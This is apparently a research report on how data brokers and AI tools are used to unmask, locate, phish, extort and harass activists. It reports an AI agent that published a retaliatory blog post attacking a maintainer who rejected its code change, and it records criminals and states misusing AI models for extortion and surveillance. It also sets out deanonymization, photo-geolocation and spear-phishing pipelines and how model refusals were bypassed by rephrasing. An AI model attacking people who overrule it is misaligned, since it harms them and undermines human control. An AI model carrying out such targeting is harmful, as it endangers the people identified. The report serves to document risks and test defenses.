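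#### The priest

The location-data case closest to the targeting of one chosen person involved a senior American priest. In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, published an article about him based on commercially available records from Grindr, a dating app for gay men. The records contained no names, but The Pillar matched a phone to the priest because the phone repeatedly appeared at his residence, his office and a family house. It then reported that the phone had been at gay bars, and the priest resigned.

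The FTC cites the case as an example of the harm location data can do, but does not name the group or its data supplier. Mobilewalla also handled some records from Grindr, but the FTC does not connect them with the priest. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that a group of conservative Catholics in Colorado had spent millions of dollars on dating-app data and passed information about priests to bishops. Data on a whole group can therefore be expensive, even if each further search costs very little.

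### Whether anyone has used the data against union organizers

According to the FTC, the data broker Mobilewalla tried to geofence a workplace and track where union organizers traveled, but no public evidence shows that the attempt worked. The FTC's complaint describes it as an experiment. It does not identify the workplace, the union or a client, and it gives no date or result.

Mobilewalla also drew geofences around certain healthcare centers and the home addresses of a set of employees so that a client could "poach these nurses" for a competitor. Although the aim was to hire them, the case shows that a business was willing to use location data on another employer's staff.

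Another Mobilewalla client proposed a use much closer to surveillance of activists. It wanted to geofence the homes of people involved in a private lawsuit and trace where they had gone over the previous two years, including any visits to federal law-enforcement offices. Such a search could expose a whistleblower. The FTC does not say whether Mobilewalla carried out the search.

Location data would work best against organizers whose movements stand out. A geofence around a warehouse would capture everyone who works there, but few of those people would later visit a union office or a series of co-workers' homes. An employer would still have to guess what the visits meant. There is no known case yet of an employer obtaining an organizer's movements from a broker and acting on them. Such a case could easily stay hidden, because a worker who loses a shift or a job may never learn what information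 the manager had.

### The attacks on Minnesota legislators

Early on 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, went to the homes of Democratic politicians in the Minneapolis suburbs. He shot state senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, and tried to shoot their daughter, Hope. About 90 minutes later he killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband, Mark. He also drove to the homes of two other lawmakers.

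Investigators found notebooks in Boelter's car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, Hortman's home address beside her name, and a long list of people-search sites (404 Media). The list alone did not prove that he had used the sites, but in June 2026 he admitted in court that he had planned the attacks for months and found the lawmakers' addresses on people-finder websites (MPR News, *Boelter pleads guilty in lawmaker attacks, agrees to two life sentences*, 2026). He pleaded guilty to all the federal charges, which included stalking and murder (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*). In July he received two consecutive life terms (Scripps News, *Killer of Minnesota Democratic lawmaker and husband sentenced to consecutive life terms*, 2026).

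Before Boelter's plea, experts told The Record that his case had produced the strongest evidence yet linking a data broker to the murder of a public official. One of them, Jeff Jockisch, works for a company that sells digital protection to executives, so he has a commercial interest in people taking the risk seriously, but Boelter's admission supports his view of the evidence.

Boelter may not have needed the brokers. Many Minnesota legislators choose to make their home addresses public, according to the Star Tribune, so he might have found some of them elsewhere. But for a tenant organizer or a clinic volunteer who has never published an address, a people-search site may be the easiest place for a stranger to find it.

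The victims were politicians, but anyone who knows an activist's name can look up their address on the same sites. According to Gizmodo, Boelter's list also included abortion providers. Activists may have less protection than legislators, who can ask the police or their parliament for security.

Finding an address is only part of targeting someone. A people-search site gives a home address but does not show whether anyone is there, and Boelter still had to drive to each house and persuade someone to open the door. Location data can reveal a person's routine, but buying it usually takes more money and effort than searching by name.

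### What the data cost and whether sellers check buyers

The legal scholars Adler, Kadri and Sharma (2025) write that Boelter assembled his information for "less than the cost of a tank of gas" and describe dossiers on 45 lawmakers that included daily routines. 404 Media's description of the notebooks supports a narrower claim, that they contained a list of names and an address for Hortman. The low price is plausible because people-search sites sell to ordinary consumers, but it does not come from a controlled purchase.

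Test purchases provide better evidence. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data on US military personnel, including names and home addresses, for as little as 12 cents a person. That price applied to bulk orders, so someone who wanted a single record might have to pay for thousands. Some brokers refused to sell to buyers they could not verify, but others made few checks.

Journalists have sometimes obtained location data for free. In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that a US broker had given them a sample with 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany. In 2025 they and several partners described similar samples from Belgium, which included phones belonging to European Union staff. The brokers offered the samples as advertisements for paid subscriptions. The journalists traced some phones to their owners' homes.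 Someone who gets a free sample cannot choose whom it covers, but it may happen to include a person they want to target.

These purchases show what a careful buyer could obtain from particular sellers, not how brokers behave in general. The Near and Mobilewalla documents show that controls inside those two companies were also weak. Near let an advertising agency outline hundreds of clinics, and according to the FTC, Mobilewalla did not restrict which characteristics it used to build audience segments. Regulators have since ordered some brokers to change their practices, and some states have given residents the right to have their records deleted.

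### Ordinary searches and AI

Published accounts of these cases do not describe any use of a language model or AI agent. Boelter used websites that anyone can search by name. Near's clients drew shapes on a map, and Mobilewalla's software compared stored coordinates with those shapes. Discover-Tech's spyware ads also used conventional software.

Identifying a phone's owner used to take more human work, because someone had to look up the address, find out who lived there and decide which resident owned the phone. In 2007 the researcher John Krumm tried to automate this for 172 drivers by looking up their inferred home locations in a telephone directory. He correctly named about 5% of them.

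*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested whether AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify people from location data. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location data around each person's real home and workplace. The agents located each home and workplace, looked up their addresses and checked a building register to see whether the home was a house or an apartment block. They then searched public directories and employers' websites for a resident whose job matched the workplace. They stopped if the evidence was too weak.

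The agents named 19 people and got 18 right. The researchers judged that public information was sufficient to identify 25 of the volunteers, so the agents found 72% of those who could be found and 42% of the whole group. Each attempt took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24 in model fees. Dividing the cost of all 43 attempts by the 18 correct names gives:

**43 × $2.24 ÷ 18 = about $5.35 per correct name**

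This excludes the price of the location data and the work of building the system. The researchers did not give a human investigator the same task, so they could not measure how much the agents saved. The comparison with Krumm is also loose, because his drivers were in another country and many of their addresses had no directory listing.

Swiss public registers helped the agents, and volunteers listed in a residential register were easier to identify. Simulated data may also be cleaner than a broker's, but real records could include regular visits to a sports club or a union hall, which would give an agent more clues. Thees and his co-authors expect people to be able to run much of this process with open-weight models on their own computers, which would leave no usage logs with an AI company.

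## What experiments show about AI identifying and locating people

An organizer who posts under a pseudonym may still reveal an employer, a city, a past job and an unusual hobby. A patient investigator could always piece such details together, but pseudonyms have protected people mostly because that work was too expensive. AI agents can now do it for a few dollars a person. They often succeed with people who have left traces of their professional lives online, and much less often with others.

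### Naming people from their posts

The most detailed test is in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026). The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model turned each user's comments into a description of the person. It then deleted names, web addresses, usernames and anything else that would lead a search straight to that person, but kept details such as universities, cities and interests. An AI agent received the description, searched the web and either named someone or gave up.

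The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on almost all the others. Its recall, the share of all the people sought that it identified correctly, was 67%. Its precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent did worse in two smaller tests on Reddit. Of 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages in a career forum for software engineers to get résumé advice, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. It probably identified so few because many of their comments were about general software topics and mentioned no employer or project.

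None of these people had really been hiding, so the researchers tried a more realistic case, using interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They picked 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine names right and two wrong because those two conflicted with the transcripts. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the nine, since there is no public list of participants.

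### Matching two sets of accounts

The agent used a commercial search engine, which made it hard to tell how much of the success was due to the AI. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a method that compares two collections of accounts in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and lists the facts that could identify them.
2. **Search.** Software converts each list into a series of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It then picks the closest candidates.
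3. **Reason.** A language model compares the candidates on this shortlist and chooses the most likely one, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but also fewer people found.

The main test of this method involved matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of them, compared with 0.1% for an older method. The older method was adapted from a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and it can only compare fixed categories such as employers and programming languages. The new method's search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

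AI helps less when the data are already in neat tables. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents identified 79.2% of people in a sparse version of the Netflix data, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. The agents also sometimes identified people unprompted during harmless tasks.

How much a person posts also matters. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between two groups of film forums, as if each user had two accounts, and tried to match the halves using only the films discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

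### What it would cost to unmask a workers' forum

Suppose an employer wants the names of 1,000 people who post under pseudonyms in a workers' forum. The career forum is the closest of the tested groups, although its members were software engineers. At the rates measured there, the agent would produce:

**1,000 × 9/36 = 250 correct identifications**

**1,000 × 1/36 ≈ 28 false accusations**

The table compares this with the Hacker News rates and with a human investigator. The investigator's figures are assumptions: $50 an hour, three hours per poster, and the same accuracy as the agent in the career forum.

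| | Agent, career-forum rates | Agent, Hacker News rates | Human investigator (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1,000–$4,000 | $1,000–$4,000 | $150,000 |
| Correct identifications | 250 | 669 | 250 |
| False accusations | 28 | 74 | 28 |
| Cost per correct name | $4–$16 | $1.50–$6 | $600 |

On these assumptions, the agent is roughly 40 to 150 times cheaper than the investigator, who would also need about a year and a half of full-time work. Lermen and colleagues say only that the job could take a person hours, and they did not test people on the same profiles. If a skilled investigator needed just half an hour per poster, the work would cost $25,000, still at least six times the agent's cost.

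The estimated number of false accusations is very uncertain because it is based on a single mistake among 36 people. A 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, or 5 to 140 people in a forum of 1,000. An employer that doesn't need proof might act on every name, including those of workers who had never posted.

#### When many posters cannot be found

Everyone in the agent's Hacker News and Reddit tests had an online profile to find. Many members of a real workers' forum would have no LinkedIn page or personal website, and any name the agent gave for them would probably be wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect, here with simpler letters:

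**Precision = f × r ÷ [f × r + f × w + (1 − f) × u]**

Here *f* is the share of posters who can be found. Of those, the agent names a share *r* correctly and a share *w* wrongly. It also gives a name for a share *u* of the posters who cannot be found. In the career forum, *r* was 25% and *w* was 2.8%. The researchers did not measure *u* for the agent, so this example assumes it is also 2.8%.

| Findable posters out of 1,000 | Correct names | False accusations | Precision |
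|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 28 | 90% |
| 500 | 125 | 28 | 82% |
| 200 | 50 | 28 | 64% |
| 100 | 25 | 28 | 47% |

The employer pays for 1,000 attempts in every case. With only 100 findable posters, each correct name costs $40 to $160, and more than half of the names are wrong.

A cautious attacker could raise the confidence threshold. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile because it requires the method to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such accounts.

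An employer also has a staff list, which the agent lacked. If every poster works at the same warehouse, there may be only 800 candidates, and almost every poster has a match among them. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. However, a personnel file may reveal less about a warehouse worker than LinkedIn does about a programmer.

### Lower cost or greater skill

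Lermen and colleagues think AI mainly makes unmasking people cheaper, rather than exceeding human ability, because the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice. Their results fit this view but can't prove it without a human comparison. AI may well outdo people at tedious searches, since few people would read the comments of thousands of strangers.

The researchers also acknowledge that their tests probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. People who link to their own LinkedIn pages may not care much about anonymity, and may reveal more in their comments than someone with a reason to hide. Some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts may also have been in the models' training data. The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to hold for more careful users, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more often about them. But wrong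 names make up a larger share of the results when fewer people can be found, as the forum example shows.

### Results with newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 do better, and some of them can run without oversight from an AI company. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 set-ups on 822 invented interviews about using AI at work. They based each interview on facts about a real person who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit, and removed direct identifiers. The five best set-ups each named 47% to 48% of the people and averaged 41 to 258 seconds per interview.

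Two of those five used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download. A provider can refuse a request or close an account on its own service, but has no such control over a downloaded copy.

The models' confidence was also a fairly good indicator of whether they were right. When Wen and Li counted only the names that a model gave with high confidence, precision was between 89% and 97% for the six strongest set-ups with web search. An attacker could avoid most false accusations by ignoring less confident answers, but would miss some people.

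Finding the right web page was the hardest part. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up retrieved the name for only 53% of interviews. Three open-weight models also named between 15% and 28% of people without web search, using what they had learned in training, so limiting search results would not protect those people.

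The invented interviews were about unusually visible people, roughly half of them journalists, filmmakers, company heads or professors. On average, the AI set-ups confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with many other people.

Wen and Li also ran agents on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, most of them with people in ordinary lines of work. They accepted a name only if at least three of four runs identified the same person, which happened for 43 interviews (3.4%). For a typical worker, 3.4% may be a better guide than the 48%, although the real interviews were not about labor disputes, and nobody could check the 43 names against a list of participants.

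### Recognizing a writing style

Someone who never mentions a job or a city may still have a recognizable writing style. Stylometry measures writing habits such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of rare words. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined these measurements with analysis by a language model, GPT-4.1, and tested the combined method on news articles.

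The agent was useful for checking a suspicion about who wrote an article. It was given 500 of a journalist's earlier articles and asked whether that journalist had written another one. It scored 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, where guessing would score about 0.5. The score fell to 0.674 with only ten earlier articles, and to 0.363 when the agent had to choose among ten possible authors with 500 articles from each.

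Finding an unknown author was far harder. The agent's first choice was right for 7.8% of articles when it could search a database of journalists and their work. Without the database it never succeeded, mainly because the true author was rarely among the candidates it found on the web.

The first task is more realistic for an employer, since a manager who suspects three people of writing an anonymous leaflet may have hundreds of their work emails. The experiment used polished, edited articles, and short posts or messages could give a different result.

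Chatbot conversations can also be linked to the people who wrote them. Some people use services that hide their identity from the chatbot's provider, but the provider can still read what they write. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared anonymous conversations with users' earlier ones. They correctly linked at least one conversation for about 50% to 75% of users in one dataset, but for no more than about 10% in another. The method also made many errors at these rates, because the researchers allowed it to wrongly accept 10% of people who were not in its records.

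### Locating a photograph

Photographs can then help locate the person. Phones often store coordinates in a photo file, but many websites remove them. AI models instead estimate the location from clues in the picture, such as shop signs, road markings, plants and building styles.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI models and people could tell where a photo was taken, using 500 photos from California that included selfies and pictures of private homes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 564 meters, the limit for "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law, for 19.7% of the photos, and GPT-5 did so for 17.4%. A group of 268 people without special training, who could search the internet, managed 6.0%. This supports part of the argument about cost, since anyone with a chatbot can now beat an untrained searcher, but the test did not include expert investigators.

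Later experiments extended this to the rest of the world. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 outdoor photos with no famous landmarks. Their method has a model list the visible clues, then use web searches to narrow the location from country to city to street. With Gemini 3 Flash, it placed 25.7% of the photos within one kilometer and 58.5% within 25 kilometers. The whole run cost $95, or about $0.70 for each photo placed within a kilometer.

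The newest general-purpose models perform at a similar level on photos from Flickr. In *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of 4,536 photos within a kilometer of where they were taken, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. The Flickr set is not comparable with the landmark-free set, so these figures do not show whether models have stopped improving.

Jiang and colleagues also found that earlier tests had exaggerated the abilities of specialized location software. About 75% of the Flickr test photos came from people whose other photos were in the software's reference collection, so it could partly recognize the photographer instead of the place. The best specialized system located 32.7% of the photos to within a kilometer with the full collection, but only 12.1% after the researchers removed those photographers' pictures. A stalker therefore no longer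 needs special software to locate a stranger's photo. The finding also suggests that people who have already published many photos with locations attached may be easier to find through a new one.

In a city, a location estimate accurate to within a kilometer can still leave thousands of possible homes. But if the attacker already has a name, that estimate may be enough to pick the right entry on a people-search site. Several photos from the same balcony or bus stop might narrow the location further, though these experiments tested photos one at a time.

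### Searching by face

Face search can identify a stranger from a photo. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this with a system called I-XRAY. They streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to a computer, which sent the faces it detected to PimEyes, a commercial face-search engine. A language model then inferred a likely name from the web pages PimEyes found, and people-search sites supplied details such as a home address.

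The students built I-XRAY entirely from existing parts, which they connected so that no one had to do the steps by hand. The system could both identify and locate a person, and someone could use it while standing near that person at a demonstration. Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code, but they published instructions for removing oneself from the databases they had used. They later founded Halo, a company that makes smart glasses.

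I-XRAY was a demonstration with selected successes, and its makers did not publish how often it failed or named the wrong person. It depends on the target's face appearing with their name somewhere on the public web, so a union official who appears in news photos is more exposed than a coworker who has never posted a picture. Laws on collecting face data affect whether companies can offer such searches.

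### Defenses and their measured effects

Changing the text or photo before publication has the best measured results of the proposed defenses, while limits on bulk collection have hardly been tested.

#### Limits on collecting posts

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how quickly outsiders can download users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures could hinder someone comparing thousands of accounts, but the researchers did not measure the effect. Someone targeting a single organizer needs only that person's posts, which an ordinary reader can open. The limits also don't protect posts that others have already copied, such as those in the publicly available archives of Reddit comments that the researchers used.

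#### Refusals by AI models

AI companies can train models to refuse requests to unmask or locate people. In the California photo test, Claude models gave a usable address for 9% to 24% of the photos when asked for one guess, compared with 78% for GPT-5. Some of the missing answers may reflect uncertainty rather than a safety rule. When asked for the same information in a different way, the models answered for most of the photos they had not located before.

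Refusals of text requests are similarly weak. Zhang and Zhang found that their model usually refused only when a request openly asked it to unmask an author. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting attempts to unmask people, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

Wen and Li tested a related measure, a standing instruction not to identify anyone. On a sample of 143 interviews, it cut the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. At the extremes, the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting fell from 95% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the right one in its searches.

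The instruction can make a company's own service safer, including against accidental identification, but it does nothing against attackers who run an open-weight model themselves, because they would leave it out.

#### Rewriting text

Wen and Li used the same 143 interviews to measure how editing the text before publication affects the identification rate. The starting rate is high because the sample included only interviews that at least one set-up had solved.

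| Change to the text | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 62.0% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model flags as risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking names, the usual way to anonymize text, helps least because a job description combined with a project and a date can be as revealing as a name. False details work better, but the strongest model still named 57% of the people. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. False details can also direct suspicion at a real person who fits them.

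Telling a model exactly which habits to change disguised writing style best. Zhang and Zhang's agent listed the features that had identified an author, and a model rewrote the article to change them. The score for checking a suspected author fell from 0.827 to 0.561, close to chance, compared with 0.762 after a plain paraphrase. In the open search, the agent's top three choices included the true author for 1.2% of articles, down from 15.6%.

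*I Am No One* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model first summarizes an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Five sample texts are enough for a stable summary, so activists would not need a large archive to protect their writing. An attacker could presumably also build a profile from five texts.

Rewriting is practical for a leaflet or a statement, but tedious for every comment in a forum. It also changes only how something is written. If only one person in a building could have seen the accident described in a post, rewording the post will not hide who wrote it.

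#### Editing photos

Small edits can protect a photo well because locating it precisely often depends on minor details. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, signs were visible clues in 69% of the photos that the model placed within a kilometer of their true location. Their defense changes about three details per photo to suggest a different, plausible place. This reduced the share placed within a kilometer from 25.7% to 3.8% and cost about six cents a photo. In a test with another model, removing the clues lowered the share only from 17.0% to 10.9%, while replacing them with false ones lowered it to 2.5%.

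*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined photo edits with slight distortions designed to confuse AI models. Across several models and methods of attack, the share of photos matched to the right city fell from 41.2% to 9.9%. The median cost was $0.32, and the process took about eight minutes. People who compared the pictures rated their quality at 4.43 out of 5.

These tools suit holiday snapshots better than photos of a picket line. Activists often publish pictures to document what happened at a particular place, and an edited sign could destroy a picture's value as evidence. The user must also give the tool the original photo and its true location, so unless the tool runs on the user's own equipment, an outside company receives the information the user wants to hide.

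## What experiments and misuse records show about AI phishing, extortion and harassment

A deceptive email is one of the cheapest ways for an attacker to reach an organizer whose name and workplace they already know. In trials, AI systems have looked people up and written to them for three or four cents per person. AI companies have also caught criminals and government agencies using their models for extortion, surveillance and harassment. There is much less evidence of private actors using AI this way against activists.

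### Trials of AI-written spear phishing

A small trial in 2024 suggested that AI had caught up with human experts at phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 101 people, who were recruited mainly around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI agent searched the web for information about each person, and a language model used it to write an email with a link. In the fully automated group, 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for an email by human experts.

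The agent's information was accurate and useful for 88% of people, and for 4% it described someone else. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, most of it spent on research. The automated version cost roughly four cents per email.

The comparison with human experts was not quite fair, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. Participants also gave their university and field when they signed up, which helped the AI find the right person. The journal article *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same 101 participants, so it is not a second trial.

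A much larger trial found that AI still did worse than a skilled person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web for it, and language models turned the first five results into a profile, chose a fake sender from a prepared list and wrote the message. About half of the employees had no public information linked to their address, so they received only generic emails. For comparison, a senior security researcher manually wrote emails to 100 employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

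| Type of email | Clicked, 2024 trial | Clicked, 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalized by AI, corrected by a person | 56% | not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |

The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent, and would be 10.4% as a share of those delivered, the basis for the other 2026 figures. Only 99 people received the expert's emails, but the 95% confidence interval for their click rate is about 17% to 34%, well above the AI's result. In an earlier trial by Heiding with 112 people, humans' emails also did better, with click rates of up to 79%, against 44% for AI.

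Click rates at the university may have been lower partly because it had warned staff that an exercise was coming. The researchers also used small models that anyone can download. ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal test, so a stronger model would probably have done better, though the study did not measure by how much.

Employees with the most public information about them clicked links in the phishing emails about half as often as the others. The models paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details when given a long profile, which made the emails less personal. Well-known people may also be warier of emails from strangers.

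A 10% click rate is high enough to threaten a whole organization. If an attacker writes to 30 staff members, and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is:

**1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%**

An attacker who wants one particular organizer's mailbox can't rely on a colleague falling for a phishing message, but can keep sending messages to the organizer. The climate campaigner Kert Davies received more than 80 phishing messages, all from people working without today's AI.

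Other studies measure people's opinions of emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-generated emails based on public social media posts as more realistic than examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The more personal an email was, the less suspicious they found it. These ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, because people read emails more carefully when judging them for a study than when checking their own inbox.

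### What a click proves

Neither trial tried to break into anything. The links led to a survey in 2024 and to a page about the exercise in 2026. To take over an account, an attacker usually needs more than a click:

**Chance of a break-in = chance of a click × chance that the person then gives up a password × chance of getting past any second login check**

Multiplying invented values of 10%, 40% and 25% gives a 1% chance per person, or about a 26% chance for at least one person in an organization of 30. A second login check can protect people who have already been fooled, but in a one-click spyware attack, the click may be enough if the phone has a flaw the spyware can exploit.

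The university's spam filter would have offered little protection in the 2026 trial. The researchers had exempted their server from it, but when they tested it on their emails, it flagged one of 3,949. An AI model might do better. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for suspicious emails, it caught 97% of 363 phishing messages and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that the tool is practical, since the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%.

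AI-assisted phishing has led to real break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose operators used Claude to register web domains, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. They mainly tricked people into approving the attacker's device through a genuine login page, so a second login check might not have helped. They took mail from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. Anthropic doesn't say how many emails they sent, so their success rate can't be compared with the trials.

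### Extortion with an AI agent

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Claude scanned thousands of network entry points, helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal had falsely told Claude that this was authorized security testing.

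The criminal targeted organizations with weak security, not activists. But Anthropic's reconstructed examples include a "profit plan" that lists an organization's donors and suggests threatening the largest ones individually with exposure. Anthropic does not report that any donor received such a threat. For a group that supports a banned movement or an unpopular cause, a donor list could be the most dangerous file to lose.

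Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier, a program that flags suspicious use, so that its routine checks would catch similar activity in future. This suggests that those checks had not caught this case early.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes similar attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Another intrusion hit an unnamed nonprofit. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It also says it chose its most notable cases, so they do not show what the average criminal can do with AI.

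### Tools for watching critics and protests

The clearest surveillance cases involve states. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that one religious-affairs intelligence office in China, using an AI assistant, had replaced "many teams of analysts" and carried out thousands of investigations a month. Other Chinese officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to suggest whom to question or monitor more closely.

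In Mali, a single consultant for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile-phone operators and compiles dossiers on people. The consultant may count as a private actor, but the client was a state.

Two other cases involve tools apparently meant for sale. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was not yet in use, and its intended customer is unknown. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an earlier case, "Peer Review", in which users apparently based in China asked ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a social-media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool had supplied Chinese authorities with live reports on protests in the West, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance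 Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, so the pitches are weak evidence of what the tool could do.

OpenAI later banned users who appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities and wanted profiles of particular people. The models gave them only publicly available information, according to IT Brew (2025). However, public information is often enough to find someone's employer or home.

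### Impersonation and harassment

The most detailed account of organized harassment concerns a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and other critics, which is how OpenAI learned about them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several claims in those reports:

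- Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.
- They spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian.
- They created accounts that copied the name and picture of another critic, Hui Bo, and sent thousands of complaints about his real account to X.

OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these claims. For example, false reports of Jie's death had spread in August 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account. OpenAI couldn't confirm the claim about immigration officials. As far as is known, the operation used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. It also ran AI models on its own computers, and the user claimed that it employed 300 people in one province alone.

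In 2025, the Chinese government reportedly used an AI-made video to smear Rushan Abbas, who runs the US-based Campaign for Uyghurs, according to Harrison and Wisniak.

Private criminals use impersonation too, mainly for money. One group, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to pose as American lawyers and federal investigators who could recover money lost to scams. The group used the model to help write and translate messages and to produce a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. The same methods could deceive an activist looking for legal help, but these victims were people who had already lost money to fraud.

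### The AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post criticizing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on the agent software OpenClaw. Shambaugh had rejected a small change it proposed to make the library faster, and the agent replied with a link to the post, according to Willison (2026).

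The roughly 1,100-word post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy to support the accusation, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The agent later published an apology.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, quotes a statement in which the owner denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The agent's main task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner left it running for six days after the attack.

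The agent's instructions were in plain English and contained no tricks to get around a model's safety training. They called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post. His best evidence is the activity log. According to The Shamblog, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. The log covers only public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, so it can't show what the owner told the agent in private. No one has verified the owner's statement.

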